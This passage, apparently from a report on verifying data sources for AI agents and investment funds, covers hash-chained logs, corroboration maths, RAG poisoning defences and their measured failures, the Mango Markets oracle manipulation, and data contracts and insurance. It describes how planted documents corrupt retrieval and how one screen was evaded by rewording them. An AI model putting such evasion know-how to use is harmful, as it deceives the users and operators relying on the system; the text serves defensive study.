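Documents need the same treatment as tools. If an agent relies on a document for its rules, such as a returns policy or a list of approved suppliers, the operator can give it a fixed copy and replace that copy only after a review. This would have stopped the attack in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, in which an outsider added harmful "holidays" to a document that the agent had saved only as a link. For other pages, software can save a copy of what the agent reads each time. The copy has to come from the agent's own connection, since a website can show agents a different page from the one it shows people.

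Saved copies are less convincing as evidence if their owner could have edited them. An append-only log, like the shared one in the SCITT standard, makes such edits visible, usually by tying each entry to everything before it with a hash:

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and Lₙ is the state of the log after n entries. Changing entry 5 changes L₅ and every later value. Anyone who wrote down L₉ last week can recompute it and see the mismatch. Version control systems such as Git, which track changes to code, link their records in a similar way. Bharti reconstructed 120 past states of the MCP registry from a version control history.

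The owner of a private log could still change an entry and rebuild the whole chain, or show different chains to different customers. Publishing the latest value prevents this as long as outsiders save it and compare their copies. The log only needs to contain hashes, so a vendor can commit to a dataset publicly without releasing it. Somebody still has to keep the data, because it can't be recovered from a hash.

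With saved copies, an operator can replay a decision by running the agent again on the data as it stood at the time. Suppose the box-buying agent recorded a delivery time of five days when it chose a supplier, and the supplier's page now lists fifteen. If the saved copy lists five, the page has changed, and the manufacturer has evidence for a complaint. If it lists fifteen, the agent misread it. When the page has changed, the operator can also run the agent on both versions to see whether the delivery time affected the choice. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each version needs multiple runs. If the agent picks the supplier in 19 of 20 runs with the old page and 2 of 20 with the new one, the delivery time clearly affected the choice.

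To replay what an agent did, the operator has to keep the page, the user's request, the tool outputs, the agent's notes and the name of the exact model. If the AI company has since retired that model, the operator can still read what the agent saw but can't reproduce what it did.

### False from the start, or changing all the time

Comparing copies can't detect data that was false when it first arrived. A saved copy of the tampered temperature reading from Paris would match the weather service's record. App Annie's estimates already contained the misused figures when subscribers received them. ProbeID has the same weakness. If a tool was already malicious when the operator approved it, the recorded answers come from the malicious version. An attacker who knows an operator watches for changes therefore has a reason to publish the false version first.

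Short-lived changes can also go undetected. A customer who saved the Institute for the Study of War's map once a week would probably have two matching copies and no sign of the unauthorised edit. Hourly copies would be more likely to capture it, but they cost more to store and compare.

Fixed copies also don't suit data that has to be current. A week-old copy of a price list is safe from this morning's tampering but may be useless for buying boxes today. Alerts don't help much if the page changes every hour, because whoever receives them will soon stop reading them. Pinned software has a similar drawback, since it misses security fixes until somebody reviews the new version.

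The operator can divide a source into parts that should stay the same and parts that should change. A supplier's legal name, web address and bank details rarely change, so any difference there can stop an order until a person has checked it. Prices and stock levels can change within limits, for example up to 15% in a day. An attacker could still raise the price of cardboard by 14% without setting off an alert, and saved copies of the data alone would not show whether the increase was real.

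## Comparing sources when the answer is unknown

The box-buying agent must choose a supplier weeks before it knows whether the boxes will arrive on time. A source's past record helps, but an untrustworthy directory can build a perfect record and then supply one false account number. The agent can get more evidence immediately by looking for corroboration, which is agreement between sources that obtained the same fact independently. If the directory and the supplier's own website give different account numbers, the agent can see the conflict before it pays.

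Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error in another more likely. Two buyers who each test a sample box are close to independent, but two websites that copied the same price list share any errors in it.

### Five sources and one vote

Suppose the agent asks five independent sources a yes-or-no question, such as whether a factory has reopened, and each source is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three sources are:

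- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.810%
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- all five wrong: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

If five independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 0.86% of the time. But if three of the five copied one original, those three always agree and decide the vote, so the majority is wrong whenever the original is, which is 10% of the time. If only two of the five share an original, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

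Copying matters even more when everyone agrees. If the agent starts with even odds that the factory has reopened, and each independent "yes" multiplies those odds by nine (0.9 / 0.1), five independent reports bring them to 59,049 to 1. Five copies of one report bring them only to 9 to 1, although the agent sees five matching pages in both cases.

These figures are for honest mistakes. Someone who controls three of the five sources decides the vote every time.

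Copies can still expose later tampering, as an operator's own saved copies can. If three directories copied a supplier's bank details in January and a hacker changes the supplier's website in March, the directories will still show the old details.

### Signs of a shared origin

Shared errors are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since two accurate sources will agree anyway. Suppose two directories each get 10% of their prices wrong, and each wrong price is equally likely to be any of 20 values. If they work independently, the chance that they list the same wrong price for a given product is 0.1 × 0.1 / 20, or 0.05%. Across 200 products, the expected number of such matches is 0.1, so an operator who finds five has almost certainly found a common origin. This test requires knowing which prices are wrong, but an operator who doesn't know can look for shared oddities, such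 as the same misspelt product name.

Timing can also suggest that two sources share an origin. If one site changes its prices every Monday morning and another makes the same changes that afternoon, the second is probably copying the first, or both are reading the same feed. A fund can ask vendors under contract where their data comes from. If two vendors of card data name the same aggregator in their questionnaires, the fund should count them as one source for the cards they share.

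An attacker can remove many of the signs that sources are linked. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *TriShieldRAG* that a filter for exact duplicates catches none of the planted texts from the PoisonedRAG experiment, because a language model wrote each one separately. Pages with different wording, owners and publication dates can still come from one person. An operator can therefore often show that two sources are linked, but can rarely prove that two unfamiliar web sources are independent.

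### One answer per document

Retrieval systems normally put all the documents they find into one input, where a single planted passage can affect how the model reads the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately, so that a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it, and then combines the answers.

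For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. For free text, it counts how many answers contain each keyword, then prompts the model to write a final answer from the common keywords without showing it the passages again. The system leaves out passages that don't help with the question.

This design allows a guarantee. If the attacker can plant k′ passages, the winning answer is safe when:

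votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

Each passage counts as one vote. If one of ten passages is planted, and five of the nine genuine ones support one answer while three support another, the attacker can add only one vote to the second answer, and the first still wins five to four.

RobustRAG reduced the success rate of planted facts and planted instructions from over 90% to about 10%. When there was no attack, it answered 71% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer whatever the attacker wrote. They focused on cases with one planted passage in ten, and note that methods of this kind can work only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

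The method also needs several documents that answer the same question. Ten pages may give the population of France, but perhaps only one gives a particular supplier's delivery time. Some answers also require combining facts from two documents. If the price of a box is on one page and the delivery charge is on another, neither page alone gives the total cost.

### Three models reading the same documents

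Keeping the documents together and asking several models might seem simpler. Mohanty and colleagues used this as the last of three defences in their system. The first screened each document for suspicious text, the second ranked the retrieved documents by trust, and the third had models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta vote on the answer.

Against the original PoisonedRAG documents, the system cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. Almost all of that reduction came from one rule in the first stage, which caught documents that repeated the user's question word for word. The researchers then left the question out and gave the documents ordinary titles. All 500 planted documents passed the screen, and attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. On a second set of questions, attacks succeeded 85% of the time with the system and 86% without it.

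The later stages failed because both relied on agreement among the retrieved documents. The trust ranking favoured documents that shared words with the others, and texts written to support the same false claim resemble each other more than genuine passages do. When the three models' outputs differed, the system dropped the lowest-ranked document, which was often the genuine one, and tried again.

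To measure this, the researchers controlled how many of the five retrieved documents were false.

| Planted documents out of five | Attacker's answer given | Agreement between models (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The three models agreed most often when they were almost always wrong. Different companies had trained them, but they read the same five documents for each question, so their answers were far from independent. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the evidence conflicted, but the two smaller models outvoted it. A panel of stronger models might do better if only one or two of the documents were planted. If all five were, the models could check them only against what they already knew.

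Mohanty and colleagues conclude that answering from each document separately is the sounder design. They also suggest limiting how many retrieved documents may come from one source, which would help as long as the operator can tell who produced each one.

### Attackers who support each other

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, a system that compares documents across sources, such as clinical notes from several hospitals. It links documents with similar content and uses a trained model to score each one's credibility from its text and links. A language model checks doubtful documents against common sense. The system drops documents with low scores and lowers the reliability scores of their sources.

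The researchers compared SecureCollaRAG with RobustRAG, which did badly on medical notes. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, planted documents succeeded 80.1% of the time against RobustRAG, 78.8% with several sources and no other defence, and 5.2% against SecureCollaRAG. The comparison may be unfair to RobustRAG, because the researchers appear to have applied it to each source's documents separately. RobustRAG would then count votes only among the malicious source's own documents. On general-knowledge questions, RobustRAG did reduce attack success, from 72.9% to 44.5%.

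Across the datasets, models and attacks tested, SecureCollaRAG let through between 0.2% and 27.2% of attacks. It did worst against a new attack that varies its falsehoods so that they don't resemble each other. The researchers had also used this attack to create their training data, so an unfamiliar attack might succeed more often. However, they counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, and some were probably ordinary mistakes.

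SecureCollaRAG assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the sources and don't coordinate. The first assumption may be reasonable for a group of hospitals, but the second fails when one attacker publishes ten web pages.

*Cordon-MAS* (2026) tested attacks that use coordinated documents. In this system, one agent turns documents into lists of claims, a second compares the claims across sources, and the agent that writes the answer never sees the original text. Planted documents that supported one another got past the comparison 70.3% of the time. On a set of scientific claims, letting the second agent use its own knowledge to judge plausibility cut the attack's success rate from 46.9% to 26.5%, while attacks with a single document succeeded at most 2% of the time. If an attacker wrote everything the system retrieved, the system cannot distinguish collusion from real agreement using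 those documents alone. It needs outside information, such as a signature, a trusted database or knowledge of who the publishers are.

### Comparing figures instead of text

Software often compares documents through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Two texts on the same topic have a similarity close to 1. Embeddings are useful for searching but poor for detecting a changed number. Patil raised a tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500, and the similarity between the two versions was still 0.9998, about the same as after a $1 change.

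The reason is roughly that an embedding averages over the whole passage:

change in the embedding ≤ (t / n) × B

Here t is the number of tokens in the figure, n is the number in the passage, and B is the largest change in any one token's representation. The formula doesn't include the size of the change in dollars. The proof assumes that the other tokens' representations stay the same, which isn't strictly true of modern models, but the test results are consistent with the proof. A filter set to flag a drop in similarity of 0.05 caught none of the 174 altered passages.

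Patil's system, RAGShield, extracts each figure along with what it describes, for example "standard deduction, single filer, $15,000". It looks up the same item in other documents and flags any conflict. It also keeps a calendar of when agencies normally update their figures, and flags changes at other times.

To test RAGShield, Patil took 2,742 passages from five publications by the IRS, the US tax agency, and found 86 figures that appeared in at least two passages. He created 430 attacks by altering each figure in five ways: adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or lowering it about 3% to imitate last year's value. RAGShield caught all 430, and a similarity-based filter caught 79.

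This is a good result for the figures it covers, but Patil built the attacks only from figures with a second copy to compare against. The other 113 of the publications' 199 distinct figures had no such copy, so the system would have had little basis for checking them. The five publications also all come from one agency, the IRS. Patil calls two sources independent if they publish a value through different channels, even if the same office decided it. Comparing such sources is enough to catch an insider who alters one document and signs it with a valid key, but not a mistake the IRS made before publication.

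The system also has to recognise the figure. In a separate test, it missed 43 of 139 altered figures because Patil wrote them in forms the software couldn't read, such as "$15.5K", "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars" or a percentage of last year's amount. He argues that such forms are also harder for a language model to use. That may have been true of the very small model he tested, but a current model would have no trouble with "$15.5K".

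The evidence is weakest on false alarms. Patil checked for them only on 100 general passages and found none, which is unsurprising because the passages contained no government figures. In real use, two correct documents may give different figures because one includes tax or describes a different year. A purchasing agent that compared box prices this way would have to match the quantity, currency, delivery terms and date before treating a difference as suspicious.

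### Price feeds and Mango Markets

Some software already acts on outside data with no person involved. For example, a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared between many computers, can lend money against a customer's assets. It can't look up what those assets are worth, so it relies on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data such as prices.

A common way to protect a price feed is to collect several reports and take the median, the middle value. If five reporters give $100, $101, $101, $102 and $900, the average is $260.80, but the median is $101. Two dishonest reporters out of five can't push the median outside the range of the honest reports, but three can.

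Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading platform, used an oracle that took prices from three other exchanges and averaged them, according to the law firm Willkie. Customers could borrow against the value of their positions on the platform. In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, used this to borrow nearly everything the platform held. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes the steps:

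1. He opened two accounts and made opposite bets on MNGO, the platform's own token. One would gain if the price rose, and the other if it fell.
2. He bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges, which pushed up the price.
3. The first account's bet was now worth far more, so he borrowed against it.
4. He sold the MNGO, the price fell, and he borrowed against the second account's bet.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, put the total at over $110 million. According to the CFTC's *Release Number 8647-23*, he bought on the three exchanges that supplied the oracle.

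The oracle worked as designed. People were paying those prices, so signatures on the data would have been valid and the three exchanges would have broadly agreed. A median would have helped if Eisenberg had pushed up the price on only one exchange. If the price were 4 cents on two exchanges and 40 cents on the third, the average would be 16 cents but the median would be 4. But he bought on all three. Although the exchanges were separate businesses, so few people traded MNGO that one buyer could move the price on all of them.

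At Mango Markets the price itself had changed, but the suspected tampering with the Paris airport thermometer didn't make the city hotter, so a comparison with nearby stations would have exposed the false reading.

A platform can make this attack harder by averaging prices over time. If somebody pushes a price to ten times its normal level for 20 minutes, the 24-hour average rises by only 12.5%. But the average also reacts slowly to a real crash, so the platform may keep lending against assets that have become worthless. The platform could also limit loans against any token that few people trade, which works even if the price is correct.

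Eisenberg said publicly that he had used a "highly profitable trading strategy" and that his actions were legal. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but in May 2025 the judge overturned all three verdicts. The judge did find that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in New York without showing that the crimes took place there. Prosecutors had pointed to a vendor's staff in Manhattan, who helped to identify the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who couldn't withdraw his tokens (Venable, *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*, 2025), but neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg did.

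The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because there was too little evidence that he had told the platform anything false. Mango Markets had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan. Prosecutors have since appealed, arguing that the judge "ignored critical evidence" (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*). Given this ruling, anyone who runs software that automatically accepts outside data can't count on a court to enforce rules they never wrote.

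### Attacks that comparison can and can't stop

Comparison works best when an attacker can reach only some of the places where a fact is recorded.

| Attack or error | Does comparison catch it? |
|---|---|
| Tampering with one sensor | Yes, if other sensors measure the same thing |
| A directory that lies once, about a large payment | Yes, if the agent checks the supplier's details elsewhere |
| An insider who changes a published figure | Yes, if unaltered copies exist and the software can read the figure |
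| Many pages by one hidden author | Only if the operator can link them |
| A mistake that every source copied | No |
| A false claim about something only its author knows | No, because there is nothing to compare it with |
| Trades that move the real price | No, if the sources report that price correctly |

An operator also has to decide what the agent does when sources disagree. If it always follows the majority, an attacker can mislead it by publishing enough pages to form one. If it stops at every conflict, a single page can block an order, and a rival supplier might publish one for that purpose. The operator can use the cap on what one source can trigger to decide between these responses. Below the cap, the agent ignores conflicts from unknown pages, and above it, a person settles them. For bank details, the agent should stop at any conflict between the supplier's website, its earlier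 invoices and its contract, since an outsider can't easily add another source to that list.

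## Making the supplier answerable by contract

A fund can question a vendor, score its forecasts and compare it with other sources, and still end up with data that is false or that nobody had the right to sell. A good contract lets the fund stop using the data, end the agreement and perhaps recover some money. The vendor may also be more careful if it expects to lose something by breaking a promise.

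### The clauses funds ask for

The main promises are warranties. In SBAI's model trial agreement, the vendor promises without qualification that it has all the rights and permissions it needs to supply the data. It promises accuracy only "to the best of its knowledge", so it isn't in breach if it unknowingly supplies wrong figures. The checklist in Overly and Karlyn's *Data Agreements* similarly includes a firm warranty on the right to license the data but only "reasonable efforts" on accuracy. This split is sensible because a vendor can read its own supply contracts but can't recheck every card payment. It also suits the fund, which can test accuracy itself but can see little of how the vendor got its rights.

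An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses or third-party claims. Under the SBAI agreement, the vendor defends the fund if someone claims the data infringes their intellectual property (IP) or other proprietary rights.

Notice clauses require a vendor to report problems that appear after signing. A vendor using the SBAI agreement must tell the fund "immediately after discovering any possible breach" of its promises not to pass on inside, confidential or personal information. Danenhauer, Kochhar and Liberman (2022), in *How to Ensure Better Contracts with Alternative Data Providers*, draw on hundreds of contracts they handled for investment firms. They would also require notice of government investigations, third-party claims and cease-and-desist letters, and let the fund pause its use of the data while it investigates. App Annie knew of the SEC's investigation by June 2018, but the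 case became public only in September 2021. Under a clause covering investigations, subscribers could have learned of it about three years earlier, though a company that lied in its questionnaires might also have ignored the clause.

Service levels are measurable targets, such as delivering each day's file by 7 a.m. on 99% of trading days. The supplier often takes money off the bill if it misses one. FISD's *Best Practice Recommendations* include a document on service levels, response times and communication for alternative data.

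Fund lawyers write mostly about audit rights that favour the vendor. Vendors ask to inspect a fund's offices or systems, and Danenhauer and colleagues tell funds to be wary of granting broad access. Lowenstein Sandler's *Key Considerations for Alternative Data and AI Vendors to Investment Firms* suggests that vendors settle for "reasonable cooperation" after a suspected breach. A fund could ask its vendor for the same cooperation, including access to supply contracts and the records behind disputed figures. This would help only if those records exist, and at App Annie they didn't.

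Finally, Danenhauer and colleagues want a fund to be able to end the contract early if the data gets materially worse, for example because an app loses half its users, or if the vendor switches to another underlying supplier. They also suggest paying monthly or quarterly when a vendor might go out of business. This also gives the fund some leverage, since withholding the next payment is much quicker than suing to recover the last one. ZwillGen's *Eight Clauses in Data Agreements You Should Avoid (If You Can)* (2015) warns about termination by the supplier, because a customer that has built a product on the data may not find a replacement within 60 or 90 days.

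### Why an IP indemnity is not enough

Danenhauer and colleagues argue that an indemnity for IP claims, although fairly standard, can be inadequate for data, and that funds should push for warranties about provenance. Suppose a budgeting app sold its users' card records without their consent, and a vendor resold them to a fund. The SEC asks the fund how it vetted the data. The fund has to hire lawyers, stop using the data and rebuild its model. But nobody has claimed that the fund infringed their copyright or any other property right, so the indemnity covers none of these costs. If the vendor had also warranted that it obtained the records lawfully and with every necessary consent, the warranty would have been false when given, and the fund could act on the breach without waiting for anyone to sue.

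The indemnity may also fail when somebody does sue. SBAI's version covers the data only when the fund uses it "as a stand-alone product" and without modification. A quant fund usually combines card data with other data in a model, so the vendor could argue that the indemnity doesn't apply.

This is a reason not to rely on an IP indemnity alone. ZwillGen traces IP-only indemnities to templates written for IP licences, and recommends indemnities that also cover claims arising from broken laws, other violations of third parties' rights, and false warranties. With this wider cover, the fund would have help with legal costs as well as a claim for breach.

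Vendors have good reasons to resist a flat warranty. Many don't own the data they sell, so a warranty makes them answer for companies whose records they may be unable to inspect. WatersTechnology's *License to Kill* describes suppliers that license data from an owner and sublicense it to hedge funds. A supplier that keeps delivering the data after its licence from the owner ends infringes the owner's rights. Vendors also can't control how much money a fund bets on the data, and they typically want the fund to indemnify them against losses from that use. The law firm Robinson Cole says customers can reasonably push for an IP indemnity because it is standard, but vendors "push back aggressively" on changes to their liability limits.

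It makes sense for the vendor to bear the risk of a bad supplier, because the vendor chose the supplier. The vendor can also gain by accommodating buyers' usual demands on liability and indemnity. Neudata's *How can you navigate the final stages of institutional data licensing?*, a guide for data sellers, estimates that a contract that does so can save weeks of negotiation.

As a compromise, Lowenstein Sandler suggests that vendors can reassure buyers by confirming that they are "not aware of any material issues". A vendor that never asked its supplier about consent could truthfully sign that. Another clause in the SBAI agreement is much better for the fund because a vendor can't protect itself by not asking. It bars the vendor from passing on information if the vendor "knows or reasonably should know" that a direct or indirect source broke a duty by disclosing it.

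### What a warranty reveals about the seller

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, both sell at the same price, and sellers of bad products have every reason to keep quiet. Warranties might solve this, for the following reasons:

1. The buyer can't judge the product's quality before paying.
2. The seller can.
3. Bad quality makes some later event more likely, such as a car breaking down, and both sides can observe that event.
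4. When it happens, the seller has to compensate the buyer.
5. The warranty therefore costs a good seller less than a bad one, so a seller's willingness to offer it carries information.

Economists disagree about what buyers learn from a warranty. In a 1977 model by Michael Spence, better firms offer larger warranties, so buyers can infer quality from the warranty's size. In the single-seller model in Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, buyers assume the worst of a seller who offers less than full cover, so good and bad sellers alike offer it. The warranty then doesn't reveal quality, but buyers don't need to know it because full cover leaves them equally well off either way.

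The first premise is only partly true of data. A fund can learn a lot about accuracy in a 90-day trial, but much less about whether the vendor's sources had permission to sell. The second premise fails when a vendor resells data whose history it doesn't know. Its warranty then works more like insurance than a signal, although it still gives the vendor a reason to investigate that history.

The third premise is the weakest. Stolen data doesn't malfunction, and App Annie's misuse of confidential figures made its estimates more accurate. Only a customer who kept the old files can see silent revisions. When a quality is hard to verify, Grossman's remedy is to guarantee something related that is easy to observe. A vendor could guarantee a minimum number of active cards, or promise not to change figures more than a month old without notice, which a fund can check against saved copies. Checking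 these promises would expose carelessness but not missing consent.

The fourth premise has trouble too. A fund's model may combine hundreds of signals, and a trade that lost money might have lost it with correct data as well. Some funds may not sue at all, since a lawsuit could expose their trading methods. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, worked out what happens when some buyers never claim. The seller's incentive to improve quality depends on:

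share of buyers who claim × payment per claim

If half the buyers claim, a $100 warranty gives the seller the same incentive as a $50 warranty that every buyer claims on. In a second version of the model, the seller also chooses how much trouble a claim involves. Sellers have no incentive to minimise that trouble, even though making claims easy costs them nothing. Golding notes that a firm with a reputation to protect has a reason to honour its warranties well.

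Grossman's argument about disclosure is perhaps more useful to a fund than the one about full cover. If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", a rational buyer expects exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Similarly, if a vendor warrants that its direct suppliers have the right to sell the data but refuses to extend the warranty to their suppliers, the fund should suspect a problem further up the chain, or at least that nobody has checked.

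Evidence from ordinary online markets is mixed. Roberts (2011), in *Can Warranties Substitute for Reputations?*, found that a marketplace's money-back guarantee didn't substitute for a seller's reputation, in either the price or the chance of a sale, probably because buyers were slow to respond to the guarantee and doubted they would get a refund after a fraud. On eBay, however, *Reputation and Regulations* found that buyer protection improved sellers' quality and led more low-quality sellers to leave. Neither result transfers easily to data with hidden faults, because buyers in these markets can usually see whether a parcel arrived and what was in it.

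### A $50,000 feed and a $2 million loss

Most warranties come with a cap on liability. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability?* (2022) examined 289 negotiated contracts for low-risk IT purchases under US law. About 93% had a cap, most often at twelve months' fees (39% of cases). Over 94% also limited the types of damages a customer could recover, nearly always by excluding some indirect losses. Data licences may differ, but these figures are a reasonable starting point.

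Suppose a fund pays $50,000 a year for a feed, the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and each year there is a 1% chance that a breach costs the fund $2 million. The expected loss is 1% × $2 million, or $20,000 a year. If the fund can prove the breach half the time, its expected recovery is 1% × 50% × $50,000, or $250 a year.

| Most the vendor has to pay | Expected recovery if the fund always proves the breach | If it proves the breach half the time |
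|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 | $250 |
| $250,000 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| The full $2 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The cap reduces the recovery far more than the difficulty of proof does. Even $250 is optimistic, because it ignores legal costs and assumes that a trading loss counts as a direct loss. A fund would rarely spend $200,000 on a lawsuit to win $50,000, so this warranty is close to worthless as compensation.

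A capped promise is also a poor signal of how careful a vendor is. If a careful vendor has a 1% chance of a breach and a careless one has an 11% chance, a promise to cover the full $2 million every time would cost them an average of $20,000 and $220,000 per customer. The careless vendor couldn't afford that on a $50,000 fee. If the promise is capped at the fee and there is a 50% chance of proving the breach, the average costs fall to $250 and $2,750, so both vendors can offer it.

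The warranty may still deter carelessness, because one breach usually affects every customer. Suppose the vendor has 100 customers and could save $100,000 a year by skipping the checks that keep its risk of breach at 1%. If skipping them raised the risk by ten percentage points, expected payments would rise by $2,500 per customer, or $250,000 in total, which is more than the vendor would save. But if only one customer in ten claims, the increase is only $25,000, and the vendor would profit from skipping the checks.

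Lost business can matter more than damages. If half the customers leave when a breach is exposed, the vendor loses $2.5 million a year in fees. With the same 50% chance of exposure, the ten extra percentage points of risk cost it an expected $125,000 in fees in the first year alone. To deter breaches, a fund should therefore care at least as much about the clauses that help expose them, such as notice and cooperation, as about the size of the cap.

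Without a cap, a single fault could bankrupt the vendor. If it cost all 100 customers $2 million each, the vendor would owe $200 million on yearly revenue of $5 million, and most customers would recover little. A fund whose losses were fully covered would also have less reason to limit its bets, whereas Grossman's basic result assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of failure. A cap is therefore weak evidence that a vendor has something to hide.

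Exceptions for the worst conduct are easier to justify. More than three-quarters of the negotiated contracts in Legal Evolution's sample excluded some claims from the liability cap, commonly indemnities, breaches of confidentiality, and fraud or wilful misconduct. About a third had a second, usually higher cap for certain claims, often about data. For a fund, a false statement about the origin of data belongs either among the exclusions or under the second cap.

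### Terms of service for an agent's sources

A warranty protects an AI agent's operator only if the operator can identify the supplier, the supplier has enough money to pay, the operator can prove a breach, and money can repair the harm. The last condition depends mostly on what the agent does. If an agent orders boxes for a manufacturer and they arrive late, the manufacturer can buy others and claim the extra cost. Money does much less to repair the harm if the agent has sent a customer's medical records to a stranger.

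| Source | Identifiable supplier | Able to pay | Provable breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed feed | Yes | Usually | Only of what the licence promises |
| Tool from a marketplace | Often | Often unknown | Hard, if the developer promises users little |
| Search interface | The search company, but not always a page's author | The search company, usually | Hard for false statements on the pages it finds |
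| Anonymous page | No | Unknown | No promise to break |

Even a licensed feed may come with very few promises. Under ICE Data Services' *Click Thru Test Agreement*, the accuracy and completeness of the market data "is not guaranteed" by the vendor or its suppliers. A vendor might be expected to promise less for a test, but TransUnion's subscriber terms contain a similar disclaimer. The company that supplies its data on driving violations "makes no representations or warranties" about accuracy, completeness or timeliness. An operator therefore has to read the licence before assuming that it offers protection.

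In a tool marketplace, developers may make their promises to the marketplace instead of the user. Developers who list software in Anthropic's directory promise that it complies with the law and that the information they give Anthropic is accurate and current. A manufacturer that gets a false price from a listed tool would probably struggle to rely on either promise. It can't easily bargain for more through the marketplace because, according to Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ*, the directory's terms "apply as written", with rare exceptions. MCP Market, another directory, makes users "solely responsible for implementing appropriate safeguards and human oversight" for the servers they connect. The operator can still seek a separate contract with a tool's developer, which may be worth the effort for a tool that handles payments.

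Search has a similar gap. Agents can search the web through a Microsoft service whose terms, *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search*, define its output to include "third party content". The customer has a contract with Microsoft, but the people who wrote the pages haven't signed anything. Microsoft also warns that its Data Protection Addendum doesn't apply to data sent to the service, which includes the customer's queries.

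An agent's operator has one advantage over a fund, because it can replay a decision from saved inputs to show that a false statement changed which supplier the agent chose. A fund with hundreds of signals and a falling share price will seldom have such clear evidence of what caused its loss.

### Who pays when no contract covers the loss

The law on who pays when an agent acts on bad data is unsettled. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that insurers and their customers are still working out who is liable when an autonomous system causes a loss. AI lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal (2026). But most of the litigation so far concerns intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors, so it offers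 little guidance on false data.

The Ninth Circuit viewed Perplexity's assistant as the user's tool. If courts applied that view to purchases, a manufacturer would find it hard to escape an order by blaming its agent. But the ruling was about access to a website, not about who pays for a mistaken order. Until courts rule more clearly, an operator should plan on bearing the loss unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else.

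### Insurance and its AI exclusions

Insurance can pay out even when the source of the false data is anonymous or bankrupt. But insurers are narrowing what they cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). The form defines generative AI to include any trained model that can create text or code, so the exclusion would apply to most agents.

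General liability insurance mainly covers harm to other people, so a manufacturer that overpaid for boxes could not have claimed on it even without the AI exclusion. The exclusion would matter if an agent relied on a false safety certificate and ordered unsafe food packaging that made customers ill. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the definitions in insurers' AI exclusions don't distinguish a company's own AI from a service it buys, so the exclusion may still apply when a company uses somebody else's agent.

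The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion applies to a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party produced with AI. If a fund unknowingly bought AI-written product reviews, its policy might not cover the resulting claims. Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will adopt exclusions like these, and some may charge more for the risk instead.

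Lyons explains the insurers' caution with the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system, which can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices. A false price in a popular feed could mislead thousands of agents at once. An insurer that covered many of their operators would then face all the claims together, like the vendor with 100 customers.

The remaining insurance cover has gaps. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* finds that cyber policies are the most stable source of cover for AI risks, but that insurers designed them for events such as break-ins and fraud. It also notes that a single AI failure can fall between several policies. Rooprai and Saini list Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL among the companies that sell specialist cover for risks such as underperforming models and hallucinations. An agent that correctly repeats a supplier's false price hasn't hallucinated,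 so an operator should ask whether the policy covers false inputs.

Some insurers may begin to inspect the agents they cover. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to check which sources the agent may act on.

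### Deposits from suppliers

A deposit avoids the problem of a supplier that disappears or can't pay. The supplier leaves money with a third party and forfeits it if its data proves false. If a lie would gain the supplier G, and the chance of detection in time is q, the deposit D deters a supplier that cares only about money when:

q × D > G

The deposit has to reflect everything the supplier could take before somebody stops it. If the dishonest directory from earlier could steal £50,000 and had a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed £100,000, which few small directories could afford. If every agent capped payments based on the directory's answers at £500, a deposit of just over £1,000 would deter a theft from one customer. But the directory could steal from 200 customers on the same day, and deterring that would take a deposit of more than £200,000.

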